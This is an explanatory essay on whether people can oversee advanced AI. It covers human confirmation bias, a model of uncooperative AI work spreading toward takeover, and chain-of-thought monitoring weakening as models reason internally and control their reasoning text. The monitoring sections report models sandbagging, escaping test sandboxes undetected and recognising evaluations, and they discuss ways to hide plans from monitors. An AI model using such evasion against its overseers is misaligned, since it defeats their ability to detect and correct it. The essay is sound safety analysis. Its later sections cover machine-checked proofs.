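*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) questions the encouraging trend in the Debate game. Engels and colleagues used better and better judges but kept the questions equally hard, so the better judges may have known more of the answers rather than been better at weighing arguments. A company that uses stronger AIs to answer harder questions would not get that benefit.

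Recchia and colleagues' main concern is confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence that supports what they already believe. If an overseer knows an AI is usually right, this bias could make the AI's mistakes harder to notice. They tested this with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In both experiments, the AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

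In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to the AI. They were right 71% of the time, which is less often than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. Half of them also saw arguments for both answers. The arguments did not improve their overall accuracy, but helped them when the AI was wrong, which is when an overseer is most needed.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online, or about 16 hours in all. For half of the freelancers, the AI also wrote a list of points to investigate. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without the list. Research made both groups more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. This happened even among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

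Ten other people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers. They scored 73% on average, but two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. The group is too small to show that seeing the answers lowered people's scores, but the two high scores suggest that some people could have checked the work well. As a precaution, reviewers could form their own view before they see the AI's.

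Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, in which people answered questions with help from an unreliable assistant. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering what they knew and accepting the assistant's answer to everything else. That strategy works less well as models improve, because people know fewer things that the model does not.

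The bias would be hard to avoid when overseers are judging whether a model is trustworthy. They can guess what the model will say about itself, and its good work on other tasks gives them a reason to believe it.

### A race with two stable outcomes

These experiments compare fixed models, but an AI company would use each generation to build the next one and the tools for checking it. David Johnston modelled this process for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. He divides the AI labour used to build new AI into cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct future systems, and uncooperative work, which makes this harder and tends to produce systems that also work uncooperatively.

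In the model, people and cooperative AIs produce some uncooperative work by accident, which Johnston calls leakage. His central estimate is about 6% of their effort. They also build monitoring tools, which let them find and fix some of the bad behaviour. Uncooperative AIs develop ways to avoid detection, and the growing complexity of AI systems makes monitoring harder even if nobody is hiding anything. The share of uncooperative behaviour that people can detect is

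monitoring / (monitoring + evasion),

where evasion includes that complexity. If the two are equal, people detect half of it. If monitoring triples and evasion stays the same, they detect three quarters.

The contest can settle in two ways. In what Johnston calls the endemic outcome, some uncooperative work always remains, but people and cooperative AIs fix it fast enough to stop it from spreading further. In the other outcome, uncooperative work takes over completely. More uncooperative work leads to more evasion, so people detect and fix less of it, and more of it goes into building the next generation.

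On Johnston's central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. He treats anything above 10% as high risk, partly because the model is less reliable above that level. When he varied the uncertain inputs, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs. In the central case, about three times as much monitoring would keep it below 10%, as would fixing known problems about six times as fast. Starting with better-behaved AIs would not be enough, because the share would still reach the same long-run level.

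These results depend heavily on guesses. Johnston assumes that evasion is twice as productive as monitoring, but says he has no strong reason for that number. He also assumes that all misbehaviour observed today spreads to later models, although most of it currently does not. If only a tenth spread, the uncooperative share would settle at around 1.5%. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* describes small changes in the other direction that lead to a complete takeover. The model is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting the outcome.

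Companies already measure how often they observe misbehaviour, and this rate is informative but not conclusive. Johnston looked at the point where AIs contribute as much as people to AI development. Of the runs where observed misbehaviour was no higher at that point than it is today, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the runs where it was higher. But for every run that ended well, another ended badly with almost the same amount of observed misbehaviour.

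Johnston also applied the model to AI 2027. A sudden change like the arrival of Agent-4 would cause a visible bump in observed misbehaviour, because newly uncooperative AIs need time to learn how to hide it. This supports the scenario's claim that OpenBrain would see warning signs. He assumed that at Agent-4's level, 90% of the effort meant to produce cooperative AI would produce uncooperative AI instead. To keep the uncooperative share to just over 10%, OpenBrain would have to become about 30 times better at both finding and fixing problems. On his rough estimates, the slowdown ending comes close to this, because development slows to a tenth of its speed and ten times as much safety work produces about three times the results.

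### From games to real oversight

The games give overseers some advantages they would not have in practice. In Mafia, the villagers know that exactly one player is an enemy. In Backdoor Code, every program that reaches the overseer contains a flaw, so the overseer is never penalized for being too suspicious. At a real company, most of the work would be honest. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 changes to a company's code and ten are malicious. A monitor that catches 90% of the malicious changes and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones would raise about 509 alarms, and someone would have to sort the nine real ones from the 500 false ones.

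Real overseers also have advantages the games leave out. They can run further tests, limit what the AI has access to, and ask for a simpler answer when they don't understand the first. They can refuse an action without being sure it is harmful. In tests reported in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), groups of weaker overseers kept a stronger agent's violations near a chosen rate by falling back on a cautious default.

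Engels and colleagues also assumed that the supervised AI was hostile. A merely careless AI would not choose its mistakes to exploit the overseer's blind spots, so the overseer's success rates in the games are probably too low for that case. But they may be too high for a truly hostile AI, because the models in the games were told to play a part, and the flaws they hid in programs were often obvious to people. Engels and colleagues point out that two hostile debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge. Nested oversight also assumes that a model that passes its check can be trusted to perform the next one. In AI 2027, Agent-3 is already misaligned when it supervises Agent-4.

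A gap of 400 points is large compared with the difference between some successive models. In the ratings that Engels and colleagues used, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was 85 points above Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.3 was 48 points above the Llama 3 model of the same size. With no head start, an overseer 85 points behind would win 38% of the time, compared with 9% for one 400 points behind. This partly supports Barak's case for smaller steps between models, but the overseer 85 points behind would still win five such contests in a row less than 1% of the time. The gap could also be much larger inside a company that uses an old, cheap model to watch its newest one, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

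The gap between people and AIs is harder to measure. All the overseers in the four games were AIs, so the ratings don't show how well a human would have done. Yet a chain of overseers has to start with people deciding to trust the first model. Recchia and colleagues found that people checking a fairly reliable AI did no better than if they had accepted all its answers.

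## Monitoring AI by reading its reasoning

In Engels and colleagues' games, overseers could judge an opponent only by what it said and did. AI companies have also been able to use the chain of thought that their leading models write out while they work. A second model can search that text for signs of bad intent and alert a person. This monitoring became weaker during 2026, although no leading company has announced a switch to the wholly unreadable reasoning described in *AI 2027*.

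### Why written reasoning helps

A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces each token. If a problem takes more steps than that, the model has to store its intermediate results, mainly in the text it writes. People do the same when they multiply six-digit numbers on paper. An AI trying to sabotage a complicated program would therefore probably have to write down part of its plan.

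In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) urged companies to invest in reading models' written reasoning alongside other safety methods. They acknowledged that this would miss some misbehaviour. They also thought the ability to monitor models this way might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

A monitor can catch much more sabotage when it can read an AI agent's reasoning as well as see its actions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a test in which GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, looked for sabotage in records of AI agents' work. With false alarms held to 1.5%, it caught 54% of the sabotage when it saw only the agents' actions, and 99% when it could also read their reasoning. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, longer chains of thought are usually easier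 to monitor.

OpenAI has used such a monitor on its own coding agents. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen describes the March 2026 version, which covered about 99.9% of the agents' traffic. A model read each session in full, including the reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end and passed only the problematic ones to people. This handles the volume well, but the monitor can't prevent what happens in a session because it reads the session only after it ends.

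### Two ways it can fail

A model may reason without writing its reasoning down. Researchers measure this ability by telling a model to answer immediately and finding the hardest problems it still solves half the time. They express the difficulty as the time a skilled person would need to solve the problems, as METR does with its time horizon.

The text may also fail to reflect the reasoning that produced the answer. A model might have learned in training that innocent-looking text scores well, or it might leave something out on purpose. To measure how well a model can leave things out, researchers tell it to keep a topic out of its reasoning while it solves a problem, and count how often it succeeds. They call this ability controllability. A high score shows that a model could hide something, but doesn't show that it does.

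The ability to leave a plan out of written reasoning and the ability to carry out a plan without notes are more dangerous together. A model with only the first gains little from it. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) says that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. One example is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. If a model gives a wrong answer on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, the answer looks like any other mistake.

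### The UK institute's warning

In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues of how human oversight of AI might weaken. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities. They divided oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. All three depend on features of today's AI that developers never guaranteed.

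| Task | What it relies on now | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Models behave in tests much as they do in real use | Models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour |
| Monitoring | Models reason in readable text, and many harmful actions look harmful | Models reason internally, control their text better, or do work that is too hard to follow |
| Investigating | Models keep memories and exchange messages in text, and companies keep logs | Models store memories as vectors, or keep learning between sessions |

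The last row matters because investigators need to reconstruct what a system did. If a model's weights keep changing, the version that caused an incident may no longer exist when they look for it.

The study lists more than twenty such routes and rates how likely each is to do serious damage before AI fully automates AI research, using "likely" to mean a chance of 55–75%. These ratings are judgements, and the experts disagreed about some of the most important questions, including whether hidden internal reasoning would replace text and whether companies could prevent harm just by watching what models do and blocking anything suspicious. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that some of the loss could go unnoticed, because nobody routinely tracks many of the features that oversight depends on.

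The starting point was fairly good, however. Jordan Taylor, the lead author, personally thought people could usually catch an AI that deliberately did something bad, either from its chain of thought or because it confessed. But he worried that researchers were "playing on easy-mode" compared with what was to come.

The study recommends that developers keep their most informative sources of evidence out of training. If a company penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating or merely stop mentioning it. The company could then no longer tell from the model's reasoning which had happened.

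### What the institute had measured by December

Seven months later, AISI reported on its tests of new models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which concludes that several of the features that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

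The largest change was in unwritten reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra solved, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested solved only six-minute problems.

The exact figure is uncertain. In September, AISI had put Astra at 30.9 minutes and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 3.6, and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 tests on a wider range of subjects and gave a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail ten imaginary tests with much longer questions. The researchers added these because Astra scored almost perfectly on ten of the real tests, which left too few hard questions to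 find its limit. Adding them cut the estimate from 150 minutes to 19.

Even so, the result surprised them. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that unwritten reasoning could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their entire range for Astra, eight minutes to an hour, is above the 2028 figure.

Astra's unwritten reasoning is reliable only on much shorter tasks. On the same assumptions, the length of task it completes 80% of the time is about a minute and a half. A model that had to get a hidden calculation right on the first attempt could not count on doing 19 minutes' worth.

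Controllability also rose sharply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports AISI's finding that Astra followed an instruction about the content of its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. Success fell considerably when the reasoning was long. AISI tested only models given such an instruction, so the result does not show how often they hide things in ordinary use.

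Another experiment tested the fallback of monitoring only a model's actions. AISI told models to try to escape a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain them. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 reports several reasons not to read this as an escape rate. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes runs in which it refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs across all sandboxes. If refusals were equally common in every sandbox, undetected escapes made up about 16% of runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A newer model, which AISI did not identify, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts, so the rate has not risen steadily.

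Auditing has also become harder. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

### Safer and harder to check

OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the number of flags depends on both how much a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitor catches. If the monitor had caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 45% of Astra's, the flags would have halved even if Astra behaved no better. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI relied on Astra's chain of thought for key evidence of its alignment while reporting that the chain of thought had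 become less informative.

Harmful actions that leave a trace are still much easier to catch than sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test and avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged in secret. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack.

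OpenAI also looked for hidden codes, in which innocent-looking text carries the model's real reasoning. It gave Astra mathematics problems too hard to solve without notes and told it to work on them unnoticed during a programming task. The monitor detected the extra work every time. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

Mowshowitz thinks that conclusion is too optimistic, because useful notes need not be incriminating. A revolutionary who knows that the police read his notebook can still write down train times. A model could likewise write out the harmless parts of a plan and work out only the revealing parts internally. The mathematics test was also unusually favourable to the monitor, which was looking specifically for a secret mathematics problem.

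### Why better models write less down

If Astra's design had caused the change, companies could agree to avoid that design. OpenAI's staff instead attributed the change to a general rise in intelligence. Mowshowitz doubted that this explained all of it. Based on Astra's overall ability, he would have expected five to nine minutes of unwritten reasoning, so he thought something else had to account for the rest.

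In November 2026 Wang, Low and colleagues examined the causes in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that unwritten reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls during pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If it gives the correct token a probability of *p*, its perplexity over a long text is

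2 to the power of the average of −log₂(*p*).

A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining is designed to lower perplexity, so a company can't avoid this cause without giving up one of the main ways it improves its models. A plausible explanation for the link is that predicting the next line of a worked solution often requires knowing roughly how the rest of the solution will go.

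Wang and colleagues found other causes that companies have more control over. Some design changes also improved unwritten reasoning, so Mowshowitz's suspicion may still be right. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. OpenAI had reported the opposite in March 2026, finding that controllability fell quickly with more training after pretraining. The result reversed within eight months, so it is a poor basis for long-range forecasts. Wang and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

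### How this compares with neuralese

AI 2027 predicted that the leading model would reason in neuralese by the spring of 2027, and suggested two other ways written reasoning might stop being useful. By the end of 2026, mild versions of all three may have appeared.

| Route in AI 2027 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models reason in vectors instead of text | Astra repeats some internal steps without writing anything, but still produces a readable chain of thought |
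| Models develop an efficient language of their own | Astra writes in a compressed style with some unclear phrases; AISI could generally follow it |
| Companies train the reasoning to look nice | Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have done so by accident with some Claude models |

The repeated steps come from recurrent depth. An ordinary model passes each token through its layers once. With recurrent depth, a block of layers runs several times before the model writes anything, each time taking its previous output as input. If a model has 100 layers and runs 20 of them four times, each token gets 160 layers of calculation, and the 60 extra layers add no text. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) reports studies in which such models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy, which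 gives companies another reason to adopt it.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning remained readable. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Kokotajlo replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. AI 2027's specific prediction has therefore not come true, though the commercial pressure behind it looks stronger than it did in 2025.

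Models have become better at reasoning without text, partly because they have become better in general. This is the largest change, and it fits none of the three routes. It is less dramatic than neuralese, which lets Agent-3 in the story carry a long chain of private thoughts from one step to the next. Astra still has to write things down for long problems. METR's longest time horizon for a public model, 27 hours, is about 40 times as long as AISI's 40 minutes. The two figures come from different kinds of task, but the gap suggests that most of the reasoning on a long project still has to appear in text.

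Gradual loss is more dangerous in another way, because there is no obvious moment to object. OpenBrain's researchers know when their model stops thinking in English, and in the slowdown ending they go back to a readable design. A company whose monitor catches slightly less with each release sees only fewer alarms, which looks like good news. If the cause is better pretraining, the company also has no earlier design to return to. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to design. For a harmful act that needs only a few minutes' thought, gradual loss may already have done much of the damage to monitoring that neuralese would do.

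Outsiders can read even less of a model's reasoning than its developers can. AI companies often show users a summary instead of the full chain of thought, and when AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

### Looking inside the model instead

One reply is that interpretability tools may let overseers do without the text. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems also leave a record of their activations, the numbers they compute internally at each step. If interpretability researchers could work out what those numbers mean, they could monitor a model's reasoning even if it wrote nothing down, and it would matter much less if companies adopted neuralese.

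The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from cases in which a model was deceptive and cases in which it was honest, then find weights that separate the two. For activations *h*₁ to *h*ₙ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the probe computes

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. This costs very little compared with having another model read a long transcript.

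A probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect. A fuller reading would require knowing what each part of the network does, but researchers have generally believed that a single neuron, the network's basic unit, responds to unrelated concepts. If a neuron responded to both French verbs and bridges, an observer could not tell from its activity alone which one the model was processing.

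If most neurons turned out to have one main function, monitoring tools would be simpler to build but would still leave a good deal unexplained. If 90% of the neurons in a million-neuron model had one main function, the other 100,000 would remain unclear. A list of what each neuron does would also not explain what thousands of them do together. A plan to deceive someone might involve only ordinary concepts, such as a file, a deadline and a reviewer, and the deception would lie in how the model combined them.

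According to AISI's May study, simple probes had begun to appear in some products, while more advanced methods remained experimental. Taylor's personal view was that such methods could usually find a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately given a model, provided the model could recognise that goal in itself. Taylor thought backdoors were usually much harder to catch. These are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger, and the model may be unable to report them.

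Taylor and colleagues call these tools a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Concepts inside a model may shift during training, so a probe built for an early version may misread a later one. Advanced models may also develop concepts that people don't have, though the experts disagreed about how much this would matter. The other substitutes have gaps too. Watching a model's actions works only when the harm is visible in them, and a model trained to confess its misdeeds may be honest only in situations that resemble its training.

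Unlike a probe's score, written reasoning can also reveal a plan that nobody thought to look for, in words that an executive or a minister can understand. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's probes suggest that Agent-4 is thinking about deception, and the company's leaders argue over what that means. They would have found it much harder to explain away a sentence in which the model stated its intention.

AISI recommends that developers combine methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. If two monitors each miss 20% of misbehaviour and their failures are independent, together they miss 4%. If both depend on the model writing its plan down, together they may still miss 20%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) agrees that Astra's results show the need for ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

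## Computer-checked proofs of AI mathematics

Reading a model's reasoning matters less when people can check its answer directly. Finding the factors of 99,799,811 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 1,229 divisions, because the smaller factor, 9,973, is the 1,229th prime. Confirming that 9,973 × 10,007 = 99,799,811 takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the number. For one twice as long, with two eight-digit factors, the search could take more than five million divisions, while the multiplication is only three or four times as much work. The check works the same way wherever the factors came from, even if they came from an AI that nobody trusts.

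Some of the mathematics that AI produced in 2026 is almost as easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, says that a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another polynomial map if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, they announced it in a post of 216 characters. Anyone with algebra software can calculate the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output, so the map cannot be reversed. Most of the important results, however, need long proofs, which can take months to check by hand.

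### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that confirms that every step of a formal proof follows. All the results below use a checker called Lean, in which the author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. One simple theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2*m* and 2*n*. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n*, which equals 2(*m* + *n*), also twice a whole number. A human reader would accept this at a glance, but Lean checks that each line follows from the previous one by a rule it already has, and rejects the proof if any step is missing.

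A small program called the kernel checks whether a proof is valid. The software that searches for proofs can be enormous, unreliable or even hostile, as long as the kernel checks its output. A more capable AI may find proofs that nobody else could, but an invalid step will still be invalid. In Engels and colleagues' games, an overseer's chances of success usually fell as its opponent's lead in capability grew, whereas a kernel can check proofs from increasingly capable provers without itself improving.

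People still have to trust the kernel, which could contain a bug that a clever AI might exploit. They also have to accept the axioms, the assumptions that a proof may use without proving them. Lean can list these, along with any steps left unproved. Above all, people have to check that the theorem's formal statement means what they think it means. The kernel cannot check this, because it has no information about what they intended.

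### What Lean confirmed in late 2026

Anthropic's solution to the invariant subspace problem shows what checking a statement involves. An operator is a rule that moves every point of a space in a linear way. In a finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers, every operator maps some line into itself. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. In December 2026, Claude constructed an operator that does not. Antipov (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the proof took five pages and passed a machine check.

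Go Check Yourself, a small independent website, then examined the formal version. Its *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three separate kernels accepted the proof. The site also checked whether the proof established the intended theorem. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read had built similar operators on Banach spaces, a broader class, so a theorem about Banach spaces would only have repeated their results. The claim is also false without the word "closed", and Lean correctly rejected the proof when the site removed that word from the formal statement.

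The proof also settled a disagreement. In 2023, Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper arguing that every such operator does have an invariant subspace. The proof means that both papers must be wrong, even if no one has found the mistakes in them.

OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture came two days later. An internal OpenAI model proved that a space can be topologically equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere without being smoothly equivalent to it. Two spaces are topologically equivalent if a reversible, continuous map links them, and smoothly equivalent if some such map is also smooth in both directions.

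Lean confirmed that one such "exotic" sphere exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's six papers contain much more, including an argument that there are infinitely many. The papers also give a second proof of the main result, which builds on work by the mathematician Kim Morrison. Morrison's *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) noted that this second proof had not been formalised in Lean, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison published a plan for formalising it and invited readers to have their AIs work on it. Readers of such announcements therefore need to know which statement the machine checked.

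That statement can stay short however long the proof becomes.

| Problem | Statement that people have to judge | New Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant subspace problem | Some bounded operator on Hilbert space has no closed invariant subspace except zero and the whole space | 3,753 lines |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Some space is topologically but not smoothly equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere | Up to 327,902 lines |
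| Fermat's Last Theorem | No positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2 | 13 million lines |

The count for the sphere comes from *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) and includes files that the proof may not need. Go Check Yourself noted that it had not yet inspected every definition in OpenAI's code. Someone who only wants to know whether the conjecture is false can skip most of those definitions, because the final theorem is stated using definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

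The translation of Fermat's Last Theorem, an already proven result, into Lean shows how much AI has reduced the work of checking proofs. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took him a year to repair. Mathematicians expected that translating the finished proof into Lean would take years more. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a person. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project with the same aim, told the company that such tools would reduce reviewers' workload. This is good evidence that the tools for checking improve along with the systems that people need to check.

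Even so, people can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean, without a written paper. Reading it at 20 pages a day would take 34 years. Much shorter proofs can also be hard to read. According to Quanta Magazine, the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid thought that another paper written with Claude, which was nearly 100 pages long, was very poorly written.

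People can sometimes recover the understanding by working on the result themselves. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and a large body of theory rested on the assumption that no method could do substantially better. Claude found a method that led to a bound of *n*^1.9992. For a billion numbers this saves less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring overheads, but it refutes the assumption. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) explain how they simplified, strengthened and extended Claude's algorithm. They had tried similar approaches without success. Claude verified the main results in Lean, but the two researchers made the method accessible and worked out what else it implied. Researchers in their field had spent years proving that other problems were at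 least as hard as 3SUM and a related problem about shortest paths. Many of those proofs can now be used in reverse to turn the new algorithm into faster methods for the other problems.

### What a correct theorem leaves open

A machine check is less informative when people need to act on a result. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The main paper describes a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Lean confirmed the proofs, but banks and governments could not learn from the theorem whether the encryption they were installing was still safe, which was what they wanted to know.

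A panel of 21 cryptographers had to work that out. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the new attack is faster only when one measure of the problem's size is large enough. Similarly, a method that takes 1,000*n* steps beats one that takes *n*² only when *n* is above 1,000. Both standards fix this measure at 256 and gain extra security in another way. At that size, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, making it much slower than attacks that were already impractical.

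The panel nevertheless expected the attack to improve. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could support, and design systems that let them replace an encryption scheme quickly. This advice depends on guesses about future attacks and on the dangers of keeping older encryption, so nobody could have proved it in Lean. The panel also used AI models to help estimate the resources the attack would need. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave independent cryptographers time to think by sharing drafts with them two weeks before publication.

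Outsiders can check only what a company releases. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found separate weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the details to the American government, but the public had to rely on their assurance that there was no immediate threat.

### Whether checking is usually easier

Mathematics may be unusually easy to check. But Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop debate and iterated amplification, argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that judging work is much easier than producing it in most fields, including research and development. If he is right, people could ask AIs for ideas for making AI safe and keep the good ones.

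John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied to this general view in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He argued that the standard examples come from a class of puzzles that computer scientists define by how easy the solutions are to check, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of work. His earlier everyday example was the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows hot air out of the house and so draws warm air in from outside through gaps elsewhere. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and give it good reviews. Christiano disputed how much cooling the machines lose, but the example shows how buyers can be satisfied with a product whose flaw they don't notice.

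Both can be right, because the difficulty depends on the claim. Someone can show that a number has a factor by producing it, but to show that a program has no hidden flaw, a reviewer has to rule out every input that might trigger one. A proof can make the second kind of claim checkable too. OpenAI's theorem rules out infinitely many smooth maps, yet Lean only had to check a finite list of steps.

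The overseer can also refuse work that is hard to check. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but it is easy to prove that a loop counting down from 100 will. If a company accepts only programs that come with such a proof, the AI has to do the difficult work of finding it. The company will reject some good programs that lack one, which is reasonable where mistakes are dangerous.

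Checking by computer requires a goal that people can state precisely. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. It describes a task as easy to verify when people agree on what counts as a good answer and can check answers quickly, many at once, with consistent results and a way to rank them by quality. That would help explain why AI has improved fastest on checkable work. It also means that developers have weaker evidence about everything else an AI does, including whether it is honest when nobody can verify the answer.

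Nobody knows how to write "this model is trustworthy" as a theorem. Some effects also appear too late for a reviewer to check, even one who has every relevant fact available today. A change to an AI's training may do harm only in a later model, just as a medicine may seem safe for ten years before it causes cancer.

Work designed to look good is even harder to check. An AI trained against a sound proof checker gets better at producing valid proofs, but one trained on human approval may get better at persuading people, whether or not its work is good. Checking work remains easier than doing it only if what people check is close to what they want.

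### From proofs to programs

The same method can apply to software. In formal verification, people write a specification, which states what must be true before and after a program runs. A tool turns the program and the specification into mathematical claims, and somebody proves them. The proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

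Formally verifying software used to be too expensive for most projects. Verifying the 8,700 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took researchers about 20 person-years when they did it in 2009. AI could change this by writing the proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether language models could write a program and prove that it met a given specification. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language built for verification, 44% in a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. Those tasks were mostly small, and the models are now more than a year old. A system that can write 13 million lines of proof about number theory can probably verify much larger programs, though business software rarely has definitions as exact as those in mathematics. *CSLib* (2026) describes a language called Boole, which is meant to partly address this problem by letting programmers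 put Lean specifications inside ordinary step-by-step code.

If AIs write both the code and the proofs, people could spend their time on the specifications. *Clawristotle*, a project in formal mathematics, already works this way. A person chooses the theorem, fixes the definitions and audits the final statement, and AI agents do the rest. One of its proofs is 10,445 lines of Lean, took ten days and cost about $6,300.

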